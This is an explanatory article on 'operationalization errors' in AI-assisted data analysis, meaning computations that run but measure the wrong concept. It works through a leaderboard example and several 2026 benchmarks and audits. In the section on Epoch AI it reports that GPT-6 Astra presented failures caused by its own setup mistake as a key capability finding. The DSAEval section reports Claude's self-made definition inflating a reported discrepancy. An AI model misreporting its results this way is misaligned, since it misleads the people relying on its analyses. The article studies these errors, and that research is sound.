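# Operationalization errors in AI-assisted data analysis and how reviewers catch them

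## What is an operationalization error?

An operationalization error, or "wrong definition" for short, is a wrong choice of how to measure a concept. An analyst, human or machine, turns the concept in a question into a computation that runs and gives a plausible result, but does not measure what the person asked about. For example, a city asks at which intersections a crash is most likely to kill, and gets a list of the intersections with the most deaths.

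People made this mistake long before computers. It has become a topic in AI because language models now do much of the work of turning a question into a number, and they do it faster than anyone can follow. Code that runs but measures the wrong thing is harder to notice than code that crashes, because the number it produces looks just like a correct one in a chart or paper.

### From question to number

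*Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (Mahmud and Kandogan, 2026) describes a request to identify the intersections with the highest fatality rate. An analyst needs a measure for the concept "fatality rate", such as deaths divided by recorded collisions. The measure then becomes code that groups the collision records by intersection, adds up the deaths, divides by the number of collisions, and sorts the results. Somebody uses those results to draw a conclusion, perhaps about which intersection to rebuild first. Operationalization turns the concept into a computation on data. It includes all the small choices along the way, such as which records to include, what period to cover, and what to divide by.

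The query that Mahmud and Kandogan describe ranks intersections by total deaths without dividing by the number of collisions. An intersection with two deaths in ten collisions then ranks below one with three deaths in 300, although the first has twenty times as many deaths per collision. They also describe a request for "unusually risky loans with sustained delinquency", where delinquency means that the borrower is behind on payments. "Sustained" refers to a period of time, so a query that checks each row of the table separately will wrongly accept a borrower who was late once. "Unusually" requires a comparison with other loans, which a fixed cut-off does not make.

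The system in their study was a simple data agent, a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs code on data, reads the output and reports an answer. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and wrote its queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. It had the names and descriptions of the tables and columns, summary statistics and some sample values. It had no guidance on how people in finance or road safety define their terms, so it could query the account balances but had no definition of "sustained".

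More elaborate agents repeatedly try a query, look at the output and revise the query. This helps with crashes and empty tables, but much less with a wrong definition, because a wrong definition still produces a normal-looking table.

Mahmud and Kandogan read every query and its result by hand. They counted an operationalization failure when the query was valid and ran successfully but reflected a different interpretation from the one in the request. They found this in more than half of their 236 requests. Counting only queries that ran excludes those that a database would have rejected by itself. An operationalization error is one kind of silent error, a wrong result that arrives with no error message or warning. Deciding whether a query reflects a different interpretation takes judgement, and competent analysts sometimes disagree.

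### Concepts, measures and gold answers

The idea that concepts need operations goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in *The logic of modern physics* (1927) that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) calls this statement drastic. Taken literally, it means that no definition can be wrong. If "fatality rate" means whatever the query computes, then the query always measures it correctly, and a different query just measures a different concept.

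Psychologists could not work that way, because no single procedure settles what anxiety or intelligence is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed an alternative, in which a concept (they say "construct") is more than any one test for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. In their example, a researcher might measure hunger as the time since an animal last ate. But if hunger means the body's need for food, that measure leaves out how much energy the animal has spent. Two rats that last ate at the same time get the same score, even if one ran in its wheel all night and the other slept. The score can be an accurate record of time since feeding, and the error arises only when someone presents it as a measure of hunger. In general, the fault is a mismatch between a number and a question,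 so nobody can find it by looking at the number alone.

Researchers test data agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. *EpiBench*, written by the company LatchBio, is a typical benchmark with 106 tasks in epigenomics, the study of chemical marks and packaging that affect how cells use their DNA. The agent receives data files, a description of them and some context. It must inspect the data and submit an answer in a set format. A program then compares that answer with the gold answer, which LatchBio treats as correct. Many of the tasks depend on small decisions about counting. In one, the agent must count CpG sites, places where a G follows a C along the DNA. The upstream software reports the two strands of the DNA on separate rows, so an agent that counts rows can count one site twice.

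A gold answer also rests on an operationalization, and whoever wrote it may have chosen badly. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about the criteria used to judge tests: "In some situations the criterion is no more valid than the test." Some benchmarks don't rely on a single right answer. Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, had models produce 40 whole projects and graded each against a rubric, a list of things that a good project should contain. A rubric can give credit for a sensible measure that its author did not think of, but it also leaves more to the judgment of the person or model applying it.

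### A worked example: time on a leaderboard

Suppose someone asks, "How long do models stay on the leaderboard?" The data are twelve monthly snapshots of a leaderboard of AI models, each listing the models on it that month. Four models appear across the twelve months. The example is made up and small enough to check by hand.

| Model | Appears in months | First-to-last span | Months present | Longest unbroken run |
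|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 1, 2, 11, 12 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 to 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | | 9.75 | 6.75 | 5.25 |

The first-to-last span is the last month minus the first month, plus one. Months present is the number of months in which the model appears. The longest unbroken run is the largest number of consecutive snapshots that include the model. All three are easy to code and give whole numbers between 1 and 12.

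The average stay is 9.75 months by span and 5.25 by longest run. The models' ranking also changes. C arrived in month 4, stayed for half a year and never returned. It ranks last by span but second by longest run. B ties with A for first by span, even though it was off the leaderboard for eight months of that time. A reader who sees only "models stay on the leaderboard for 9.75 months on average" has no reason to suspect that the average and the ranking depend on how a stay is measured.

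Each measure answers a different question. The span answers "How much time lies between a model's first and last appearance?", which is useful for finding the period over which a model was competitive at all. Months present answers "In how many months was the model on the leaderboard?", which matters if each month of listing brings a developer some publicity. The longest run answers "What is the longest that the model stayed on without dropping off?" The verb "stay" in the original wording suggests continuity, so the span is hard to defend for B. The verb helps less in choosing between the other two measures.

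At least one more candidate is the average length of a stay, which suits a manager who wonders how long a model will remain on the list once it gets there. A model can have several stays. A has one stay of twelve months, B has two of two months each, C has one of six months, and D has five of one month each. That makes nine stays and 27 months in total, or 3.0 months per stay. The data and the idea of continuity are the same as before, but the unit is now the stay instead of the model.

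In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that an analyst wants to estimate, including the population, the period and the unit. The question "How long do models stay on the leaderboard?" does not specify an estimand because, among other things, it is unclear whether a model at rank 200 counts as "on" the leaderboard.

The example also shows how a benchmark can miss a wrong definition. If the question is "Which model stayed on longest?" and the gold answer is A, an agent that computed spans, sorted them and reported the top row would probably say A, because A and B tie at 12 and A comes first alphabetically. The grader would mark the answer correct. With the same understanding, the agent would fail a question about the average.

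### Gaps, missing months and unfinished stays

An analyst who measures continuous presence to avoid the trouble with spans still has to choose how to define it when working with real data.

Suppose nobody collected the snapshot for month 6. The table then has no rows for that month, and code that looks for consecutive months will find a break. A's longest run falls from 12 to 6 (months 7 to 12), C's falls from 6 to 3, and the mean drops from 5.25 to 3.0. These numbers fall only because the code counts missing data as absence from the leaderboard. An analyst could instead skip the missing month and treat months 5 and 7 as consecutive. A's run is then 11 and the mean is 4.75. Or the analyst could assume that a model present in months 5 and 7 was also there in month 6, which restores 12 and 5.25. That assumption is reasonable for A but would be a guess for a leaderboard full of models like D.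 The missing month does not change the spans, so span looks like the most stable measure even though it suits the question least.

A's true duration is unknown because A is still on the leaderboard when the data end. Its stay lasted at least twelve months and perhaps much longer. If month 1 is only when someone began saving snapshots, the start of the stay is unknown too. Averaging A in as a 12 treats an unfinished stay as finished and pulls the mean down. Dropping A because its stay is incomplete is worse, because it removes the model that lasted longest and leaves a mean longest run of 3.0 for the other three. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for durations that may still be running when observation stops, has methods that treat such records as lower bounds.

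Measuring time from a log involves the same kind of choice. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026), a case study of one investigator's use of AI agents, converts the timestamps of an agent's actions into hours of "active time". One rule adds up the gaps between timestamps but excludes any gap longer than a threshold c, on the assumption that the agent was idle. Another rule includes the long gaps but counts each as c. If long gaps split the log into k clusters of activity, the capped rule gives exactly (k − 1) × c more hours. For a hypothetical log with 201 clusters and a threshold of half an hour, the difference is 100 hours. The study reports both rules and tries five thresholds.

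Showing several measures together is a good habit, as *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers scanned the internet daily for a year for openly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, to find out how long these servers stay exposed. This is the leaderboard question applied to internet addresses instead of models. For each address, they computed the active days (days on which the scan found it), the span coverage (active days divided by the calendar span) and the longest streak of consecutive active days. In the leaderboard example, span coverage would be 100% for A and C, 56% for D and 33% for B, so readers could see that B's twelve-month span had gaps and A's did not.

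The longest-lived addresses appeared on 358 of the 362 days with data, yet their streaks reached only 141 days. Failed scans may explain the difference. The daily scan failed on 15 February, 8 May and 27 September 2025, and the longest stretch without a failure, between the May and September dates, was exactly 141 days. If a day without data breaks a streak, no address could have scored higher, and the limit comes from the scanner rather than the servers. A reader who saw only the streaks would wrongly conclude that even the most persistent servers drop out within five months. This is the same problem as the missing month 6, but here it involves 152,137 addresses.

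A duration's label deserves as much attention as its formula. The study's "median survival" of 5 days is the median number of days on which an address was active. An address that answered on one day in each of five months would count as 5, the same as one that answered every day from Monday to Friday and never again.

Xu and colleagues also studied whether operators patch their servers, and two measures of patching gave very different results. The share of servers with a version older than the fix for one security flaw fell from 55.32% to 23.65% in seven months. But when the researchers followed individual addresses for five such fixes, at most 2.90% of the addresses that started with an old version had upgraded in place by the end. The share fell mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software, so the figure is correct but is the wrong measure of patching.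 Following addresses is better, though it counts a server as a departure if its operator patches it and moves it to a new address.

Analysts can settle such matters in a metric specification, a written definition of a measure that fixes the unit, population, period, formula and treatment of gaps and missing values before the analysis begins. For the leaderboard, it might read: "For each model that appears at any rank in at least one of the twelve snapshots, the largest number of consecutive snapshots that include it. A month without a snapshot neither extends nor ends a run. Runs still open in month 12 are flagged." An agent that is asked only "how long do models stay?" has to decide these details itself.

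### Other ways for an analysis to go wrong

A wrong definition is only one cause of a wrong number, and different causes call for different checks. The leaderboard illustrates the differences.

A coding bug is a mismatch between the measure the analyst chose and the code that computes it. Suppose the analyst wants the span, but the file stores months as text, and the code picks the first and last month in alphabetical order, where "10" comes before "2". B's span comes out as 2 instead of 12, A's as 9, and D's as −1. The negative number reveals the bug, but with only A, B and C in the data it might have gone unnoticed. A bug can be told from a wrong definition by whether the error would remain if a second programmer carried out the same plan correctly. A wrong definition would still produce exactly the same numbers, because the error is in the plan.

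A wrong statistical test can misstate the uncertainty even when the measure is sound and the code implements it faithfully. An analyst who compares open and closed models might treat the 27 model-months in the table as 27 independent observations, even though they come from only four models and twelve of them come from model A. This mistake makes the p-value invalid without changing the averages.

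An invented number is one that no computation produced. For example, a language model may write "the average stay was 7.5 months" when none of the code it ran printed 7.5. Rerunning the code and comparing its output with the text exposes an invented number, but it never exposes a wrong definition, because the output still matches the text. An overdrawn conclusion claims more than a sound number supports. One example is concluding from a mean longest run of 5.25 months that new models are pushing old ones out faster than before, when no part of the calculation compared earlier months with later ones.

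In real cases, operationalization errors can be hard to separate from bugs. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited HAL and tau2-bench, two public leaderboards for AI agents, and found several kinds of error. On a benchmark of airline customer service, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised system by 13 points on the tasks that touch the database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader, so only about half of its episodes received a score, and the leaderboard stored the others as failures. When Liu graded the missing half by the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed. The published figure had in effect measured how often the agent both solved the task and ended the conversation in the expected way, but readers took it to mean accuracy. If the maintainers meant to grade every episode, this was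 a bug, but readers still got a figure based on the wrong definition. Liu also found plain bugs, such as a cost column that counted some model calls twice and a check that misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error.

An operationalization error can occur even when all the arithmetic is correct. In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, Creadore and Woakz (2026) recomputed the figures of Praxa AI, an agent system, from its records. A pilot of compaction, which shortens the history that the system sends to the model with each call, had reported a 94.39% cut in input. That figure is correct for the follow-up call alone, but the cut is 46.54% when the call that triggered the compaction is included. Both percentages come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about compaction in general, but they show how much a result can depend on which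 calls are counted. Someone who cares about the size of the next prompt needs the larger figure, while someone who pays for both calls needs the smaller.

The same audit found a wrong definition that was easier to notice than the one behind the 94% saving, because its result was implausible. Among 8,395 recorded durations of tool calls, 121 equalled 2,147,483,647 milliseconds (nearly 25 days), the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold. These records were labelled as calls that the client had abandoned. Because they made up more than 1% of the records, the 99th percentile of all durations was also nearly 25 days, compared with 38 seconds for completed calls that the server itself had observed.

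A current AI model has made an error similar to that of the missing month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave leading models tasks from its own daily work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the limit on how much text a model may process or produce) too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. The low budget was an ordinary setup mistake of the sort that pilots exist to find, but Astra presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It treated "gave no answer within this budget" as a measure of "cannot solve the problem", much as the leaderboard code treated a month without a snapshot as a month off the leaderboard.

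## Which wrong definitions do data agents choose, and how often?

Mahmud and Kandogan (July 2026) found wrong definitions in 153 of their 236 requests (65%). The most common mistakes were choosing arbitrary cut-offs for words such as "severe" and checking single records for things that develop over time. Four other 2026 benchmarks cover newer models and other kinds of work, but they sort failures differently, and none gives a directly comparable rate.

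### Five types of wrong definition

Mahmud and Kandogan grouped the 153 failures by what had gone wrong and assigned each one to a single main class.

The largest class, at 28%, involves comparative words such as "high", "severe" and "unusual". The agent often interpreted these words using a fixed number. For "severe collisions", it looked for at least ten injured people, which leaves out a crash that kills three people and injures two. For "unusually large withdrawals", it returned everything above 10,000, with no evidence that this amount was unusual in those accounts. Mahmud and Kandogan suggest a cut-off of two standard deviations above the average withdrawal, where the standard deviation measures how widely the values spread.

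In another 26% of failures, the request described a process over time, such as "sustained delinquency", but the agent checked single rows. When asked for recurring overdrafts, it selected records with a negative balance. The query needed to sort each account's records by date and count how often the balance dropped below zero, recovered and dropped again.

Ignored policy definitions account for 19%. A regulator or a company decides which transactions are "reportable", but the agent used a cut-off of 50,000 that came from no such rule. For "reportable incidents", it derived a severity threshold from the data. The database does not contain the rule, so this threshold is no closer to it than a round number, though it looks more careful. An agent can only get this kind of request right by finding the policy or asking someone.

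In 14% of failures, the agent used a column or count in the wrong role. For example, it ranked the "most demanding job titles" by how many times each title occurred. This measures how common the postings are, which is closer to demand for a job than to how demanding the job is. Mahmud and Kandogan would rank titles by the qualifications they require. They found similar mistakes where the agent used a count or an identifier to measure importance, influence or risk.

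The last 13% are badly built quantities, including the ranking of intersections by total deaths. Another request was for the total amount paid back on a loan. The agent multiplied the monthly payment by the number of months, then added the loan amount. The payments already include the principal, so the formula counts it twice. On a hypothetical loan of 12,000 with twelve payments of 1,050, the borrower pays back 12,600, but the query would return 24,600.

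### How far the 65% reaches

Mahmud and Kandogan wrote the requests themselves, so they also tested the agent on other people's questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark for text-to-SQL (turning plain-language questions into database queries). On 31 questions about finance, 19 of the agent's queries (61%) had a wrong definition. They then tested it on 145 questions that BIRD's creators had labelled as challenging, from 11 databases. The agent produced no working query for 15 of these, and 88 of the 130 working queries (68%) had a wrong definition.

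The similar rates offer only limited reassurance. A sample of 31 is compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 76%. The finance data in the main study also came from BIRD, so the first check did not test a new source of data. The second check used questions selected for difficulty.

Another limit is that all the queries came from one system built on GPT-4o, a very old model by the standards of late 2026. The requests were deliberately vague, describing a task in ordinary words without using column names or the values stored in the columns. A request for "withdrawals above 10,000" would leave the agent much less to decide. Mahmud and Kandogan also don't report how often two independent readers would judge a query the same way.

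Their preprint argues that the five classes concern the relationship between concepts and computations and do not depend on any one model. The workshop version more cautiously calls the relevance to other kinds of agents a hypothesis that the study did not establish. The 65% is therefore best read as a result for an older model interpreting vague words with little more than a description of the database. The types of error are more likely than the rate to apply to other models, since versions of them also appear in benchmarks with newer models.

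### Definitions that change during a session

People often revise their definitions during an analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents keep track of these changes. Its 68 tasks come from notebooks on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and each is one long session averaging about 33 requests. In a typical sequence, a user defines "high-activity users" as those with at least 10 sessions and later raises the cut-off to 20. The user may then ask for one result with a cut-off of 5, or return to the original definition. An agent that still uses 10 after the change to 20 gets a plausible number for the wrong group of users.

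The researchers removed some reminders of earlier definitions from the requests so that the agents had to remember them. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48% accuracy. Across all the models, accuracy was 44% on requests that set up something new and 32% on those that changed a definition. It was 29% when a change applied to one request only, and 22% when the user returned to an earlier version. Part of this drop may reflect session length, because a user can return to an earlier version only after a session has gone on for a while. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of the tasks.

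The researchers had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sort 3,207 wrong answers into seven categories by cause. One category, "statistical / domain reasoning error", is close to a wrong definition. It covers cases in which the agent misunderstands a metric, a field, a population or the unit of analysis, even if the code runs. One example is a percentile calculated over the wrong group. An item that beats 90 of 100 others is at the 90th percentile of the full table but near the 50th percentile of a shortlist of the top 20.

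Misunderstood metrics accounted for at most 48% of the failures of GPT-5.4 and 31% of those of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Xu and colleagues give each model's share only in a chart, but they report in the text that errors specific to long sessions made up 52% and 69% of the two models' failures. The remaining failures also include bad plans, coding mistakes and ignored instructions.

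This limit applies to the category, and wrong definitions also occur outside it. An agent that uses an outdated cut-off makes a "state management error" in this scheme, but it still measures the wrong concept. "Cascade errors" were the largest group of long-session failures. In these, the agent handles the current request sensibly but builds on an earlier wrong result. If the agent picks the wrong population in the third request and ten later answers depend on it, one wrong definition leads to eleven wrong answers, ten of which count as cascade errors.

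When people relabelled 200 of the errors without seeing Codex's labels, they chose the same category as Codex in 81.5% of cases. This agreement is high enough to show which categories are large, but small differences between models could easily be due to labelling.

### Scientific questions

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides mistakes by the stage of the analysis at which they occur. Its benchmark, SDABench, contains 527 questions on real data and 6,000 on synthetic data, from biology, chemistry, physics, geography and environmental science. It draws partly on BLADE and DiscoveryBench, two 2024 benchmarks that tested language models on data-driven science. The models gave their reasoning and final answer in one structured response, so the results are better evidence of how models choose an analysis than of how an agent works through cycles of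 code and output.

The five stages are scope (what the question is about), variable (which columns matter), function (which method to use and how to apply it), relationship (how the variables affect each other) and conclusion. The researchers recorded only the first mistake in each answer. They then divided the number of mistakes of each type by the number of questions on which that type could occur.

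Function errors were most common in prediction questions, at 37.7%, compared with 23.0% in questions that required statistical inference and 13.4% in those that only required a description of the data. Relationship errors were the main problem when a model had to explain a mechanism (32.1%) or explore the data for patterns (29.9%). Scope errors were much rarer, peaking at 9.9% in geography. Variable errors were most common in physics, at 14.5%, often because the models recalled the right equation but matched it to the wrong variables or units.

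GPT-5.4 answered 94.75% of the descriptive questions correctly, while the GPT-4o agent had a 65% failure rate. GPT-5.4 is newer, which explains some of the difference, but the questions also differed. Shi and colleagues removed 779 candidate questions for problems such as unspecified variables and ambiguous wording. Most of the errors in Mahmud and Kandogan's study arose from this kind of vagueness. A strong model may therefore rarely choose the wrong measure when the question specifies which one to use, but still do so often when a manager asks for "unusual" withdrawals.

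### Open-ended reports

*DSAEval* (2026) has 641 problems that end in a report, and AI judges score the agent's reasoning, code and result. An analysis of the judges' comments found that 39.2% mentioned a problem with data understanding or semantics, and 35.3% a problem with the statistical method. Incomplete work was the most common complaint, at 52.1%. The categories overlap because one answer can have several faults.

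These percentages come from 8,308 "imperfect" answers by 13 models, meaning answers that scored below 10 out of 10. The benchmark had 8,314 valid answers, so the 39.2% is close to a share of all answers, including many good ones with a small flaw. Problems with data understanding were more frequent in ordinary data analysis (44.6%) than in work with images (37.9%) or text (32.3%), although the models scored higher overall on ordinary data analysis. The analysis does not break down these categories by model.

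One of the published examples contains a wrong definition that the judge did not mention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to clean 732 social media posts and label them as positive, neutral or negative with VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of text. Without being asked, the agent also compared VADER's labels with the 279 different emotion labels already in the dataset. It sorted the emotion labels with a list of 46 keywords and called everything else neutral, including "Miscalculation" and "Challenge". As a result, 422 of the 732 posts were counted as neutral.

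The agent then reported that VADER agreed with the original labels on only 42.62% of the posts, and suggested that those labels were more nuanced. The agent's own definition of "neutral" is at least as likely to have caused the low agreement, because it meant only that a post contained none of the 46 keywords. The judge praised the extra charts for their analytical depth.

### Client projects

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-License*, tested eleven models on 31 problems from paid consulting projects in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan activities such as schedules and deliveries. The agents received the original client documents with identifying details removed, and could ask a simulated client questions. A hidden program checked whether their solutions met all the requirements.

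One kind of wrong definition is a wrong goal. If a client wants few late deliveries but the agent minimises total driving distance, the program may find very short routes that still leave many deliveries late. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from implementation errors, in which the agent sets up the right problem but the code or the delivered files are faulty. Experts read the agents' work and sorted the confirmed errors into eight categories.

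Implementation was the largest category for only two of the eleven models, GPT-5.6 Sol (33.3% of its errors) and Tencent's Hy3 (33.1%). Claude Opus 5 most often got fixed constraints wrong (42.7% of its errors). For Grok 4.6, 69.0% of errors concerned the objective or the handling of uncertainty and of what is known when, as did 70.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Errors about how a situation changes over time, which resemble the row-by-row checks in Mahmud and Kandogan's study, made up 28.7% of errors for Hy4 preview and 25.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

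When the models' solutions met all the requirements, their average quality was between 97% and 101% of the human experts'. But the share of solutions that met all the requirements ranged from 45% for Hy3 to 88% for Grok 4.6. The models had much more trouble working out what a valid solution required and producing one than finding a good one among the valid solutions.

### How the categories line up

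The table below is a rough match based on the categories' names and definitions. A dash means that there is no close equivalent.

| What goes wrong | Mahmud and Kandogan | Xu and colleagues (LongDS-Bench) | Shi and colleagues | *DSAEval* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cut-off or comparison group | Comparative grounding | Statistical / domain reasoning | Scope or function | Statistical method | – |
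| Change over time ignored | Process reasoning | – | Function or relationship | Statistical method | Dynamics |
| Outside rule ignored | Policy grounding | Instruction following or context memory | – | Incomplete work | Constraints |
| Wrong column, or column in the wrong role | Role confusion | Statistical / domain reasoning | Variable | Data understanding | Data mapping |
| Badly built quantity | Quantitative reasoning | Statistical / domain reasoning | Function | Statistical method | Objective |
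| Outdated definition still in use | – | State management or context memory | – | – | – |

The biggest mismatch is that Mahmud and Kandogan sort errors by the kind of concept the agent got wrong, while Xu and colleagues sort them by cause. A percentile over the wrong population can therefore fall into several of Xu and colleagues' categories. It is an instruction-following error if the request named the population and the agent ignored it, a reasoning error if the agent did not understand which population the metric needs, and a state management error if the agent used an old table from earlier in the session. The number in the report could be the same in all three cases.

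Some categories also mix wrong definitions with other mistakes. Shi and colleagues' function errors include choosing the wrong method, but also getting the formula of the right method wrong, which is an ordinary bug. Most of their conclusion errors are overdrawn conclusions, not wrong definitions. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, a constraint may be missing because the agent misread a concept or because it overlooked a sentence in the client's documents.

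The percentages also have different denominators. Mahmud and Kandogan's 28% is a share of wrong queries, the 37.7% for function errors in prediction is a share of questions, and the 39.2% in DSAEval is a share of nearly all answers. Claude Opus 5's 42.7% is a share of individual errors, and one project can contain several. Averaging across a row of the table would therefore give a meaningless number.

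### Do stronger models make fewer of these errors?

Stronger models make fewer basic mistakes, such as choosing the wrong variables. In the results of Shi and colleagues, two older Llama models often made this mistake on more than 30% of the questions. The stronger models' remaining errors came later in the analysis. GPT-5.4 and several Chinese models mainly made function errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made fewer function errors but more relationship errors.

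The rise in later errors does not show that strong models are worse at the later stages, because the researchers recorded only the first mistake in each answer. When a weak model starts with the wrong variable, any later mistake in its choice of method goes uncounted. A strong model that picks the right variable can still have a method error recorded, so some rise in later errors would appear even if it were better at every stage.

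Shares can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one model makes 100 errors, including 30 wrong definitions, and a better model makes 20 errors, including 14 wrong definitions. The share of wrong definitions rises from 30% to 70%, but their number falls by more than half. This may be the case for Grok 4.6, which had the highest success rate in Wang and colleagues' comparison but a very large share of errors about objectives and uncertainty. Even the shares show no clear trend from weaker to stronger models, because implementation errors were the largest category for both Hy3, the weakest model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the second strongest.

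Another result of Shi and colleagues suggests that some errors have little to do with general ability. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered 5% of the open-ended questions correctly. After training on other questions from the same benchmark, it reached 53%, close to the 56% of Claude Sonnet 4.6. It probably learned, among other things, which method the benchmark expects for each kind of question and how to present the answer, since the training is unlikely to have made it nearly as good a scientist as Claude. If so, the larger models made some of their errors because they didn't know these conventions, which a more capable model would not automatically know either.

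The same applies to Mahmud and Kandogan's policy class. No model, however capable, can infer a company's reporting rule from a table of transactions. A model could notice that the rule is missing and ask for it, but that is a different skill from choosing a better threshold. In Wang and colleagues' study, the agents could ask the client questions at any time, but they asked between 87% and 98% of them before writing any code to solve the problem.

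Newer models probably choose wrong definitions less often when a request is clear, and their remaining errors probably involve harder choices. It is less certain that they do much better on vague requests. The most direct test would be to give current models the same 236 requests. Mahmud and Kandogan name comparisons across models as the next step. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch AI shows that newer models can still get a simple definition wrong.

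### What if the gold answer is wrong?

The main objection to all these counts is that the answer key may be wrong or only one of several fair readings. An agent would then fail for choosing a sensible measure that differs from the key.

In the VADER task from DSAEval, for example, Claude was asked to clean the posts, creating a new column, and then compute sentiment scores. The request did not specify whether to score the original or the cleaned posts. Claude scored the originals and found 63.7% positive and 11.2% neutral. The reference answer had 47.8% positive and 31.3% neutral, and the judge concluded that the reference answer was probably based on the cleaned text.

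If the judge was right, the reference answer is arguably worse than Claude's. The cleaning step reduced words to their stems, so "beautiful" became "beauti" and "terrible" became "terribl". VADER uses a list of ordinary words, so it would tend to miss these stems and rate the posts as neutral. A program that compared numbers would have failed Claude's answer, but the AI judge accepted the discrepancy as a difference in method and gave the answer 7 out of 10.

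Faulty reference answers are common enough that benchmark builders expect to remove many of them. GPT-5 and Grok-4 helped write 2,421 candidate problems with reference answers for DSAEval, and automatic checks and human experts rejected 73.5% of them. The reasons included invalid answers, unclear questions and files that did not load, so the share with a wrong answer is lower. After removing the 779 flawed candidates, Shi and colleagues discarded another 324 as unreliable, along with 86 multiple-choice questions that had more than one correct option or nearly equivalent options. These figures cover only the flaws that the checks caught, and the number of bad references left in the finished benchmarks is harder to know.

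A wrong reference answer can also hide errors. If the model that writes the reference and the model being tested make the same wrong choice, the grader marks the answer as correct. In LongDS-Bench, Codex wrote most of the tasks and their reference code. Human experts reviewed these, and then Codex attempted the tasks as a further check. The researchers examined cases where its answers differed from the references. This last check would have missed a mistake that Codex made both in writing the reference and in attempting the task, though the experts might have caught it earlier.

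Grading errors also go in both directions. Xu and colleagues asked people to check 450 of the AI judge's decisions against the reference answers. The judge had failed 9 answers that the people considered correct and passed 22 that they considered wrong, so correcting its decisions would add a net 13 failures in that sample. The check could not detect errors in the reference answers themselves, because the people and the judge used the same ones.

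Mahmud and Kandogan judged outputs by their own reading of each request rather than against stored answers, so a mistake in an answer key would not directly change their figure of 153. But some of the measures they preferred are also open to question.

One suggested definition of an unusually large withdrawal is any amount more than two standard deviations above the average. This selects about 2% of cases in data shaped like a bell curve, but the share could be quite different for withdrawals, which usually include many small amounts and a few huge ones. The two-standard-deviation cutoff is also a convention, much like a round number. And if the average covers all accounts, the formula would not flag a withdrawal of 5,000 that is ordinary for the bank but very unusual for the customer. The corrected fatality rate has a problem too, because an intersection whose only recorded collision killed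 one person has a rate of 100% and goes to the top of the list. Most city planners would want a minimum number of collisions, which neither the request nor the corrected query includes.

Some of these classes are disputable, so the failures can be recounted without them. The published percentages correspond to about 43 failures with comparative words, 40 with processes, 29 with policies, 21 with roles and 20 with badly built quantities. If all the agent's cut-offs for comparative words are accepted as fair readings, 110 failures remain, or 47% of the requests. If the policy failures are also excused, because nobody gave the agent the policy, 81 remain, or 34%.

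Even 34% is high, and this calculation favors the agent. It counts ten injuries as a fair definition of a severe collision, and it excludes the case where the agent made up a reporting rule without mentioning that it had none to follow. The remaining failures include mistakes few people would defend, such as counting a loan's principal twice. A second group of readers might still disagree about some of the 81, so the figure is an estimate of how many failures remain after allowing for this objection, not a lower limit.

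The results of Wang and colleagues depend less on a single answer key. Their hidden program tests whether a solution meets the client's requirements, so an agent can pass with a different approach from the expert's. The requirements could still contain mistakes. The standard for quality is a set of human solutions that had already satisfied paying clients, and several models matched or slightly exceeded it on average when their solutions were valid.

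## Do the errors persist when agents carry out whole studies?

The errors persist when agents carry out whole studies. In most of the studies below, experts who checked agents' work from the question to the finished report found wrong definitions, along with other faults, such as code that didn't follow the agent's own plan. In a whole study, unlike a single query, an agent can inspect the data, write down its definitions before computing anything, and recheck results that seem odd. But it also makes many more choices, and a bad early choice affects everything after it.

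The checks differ too much in method to give a common error rate. They are more useful for showing which wrong definitions remain uncorrected through a full analysis and how much those errors change the results.

### One inequality and 184 missing eyes

Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital ran the most detailed of these checks, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026). They used a published study of neovascular age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision and that doctors treat with repeated injections. The study's data, which cover 7,802 eyes and 118,255 clinic visits, had been released along with its analysis code, so the researchers could compare an agent's formulas, results and cohort (the group of eyes it included) with the originals.

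The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, in three forms. Chat is an ordinary conversation, Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom, including the choice of programming language and methods. Each form did three kinds of task three times, for 27 runs in total. In nine runs, the model only proposed research questions. In another nine, the researchers gave it a broad aim, with three outcomes to study, and asked it to write a statistical plan and carry it out. In the last nine, they gave it a detailed plan. One of these 18 analysis runs failed completely, leaving 17 finished analyses.

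One outcome was the time until a patient could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart with the studied eye. The original analysis included 5,978 eyes. When given only the broad aim, all six Chat and Code runs and one of the three Cowork runs included 5,794. The researchers traced the gap in the six Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality in the code, such as "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", which excluded the 184 eyes exactly on the boundary.

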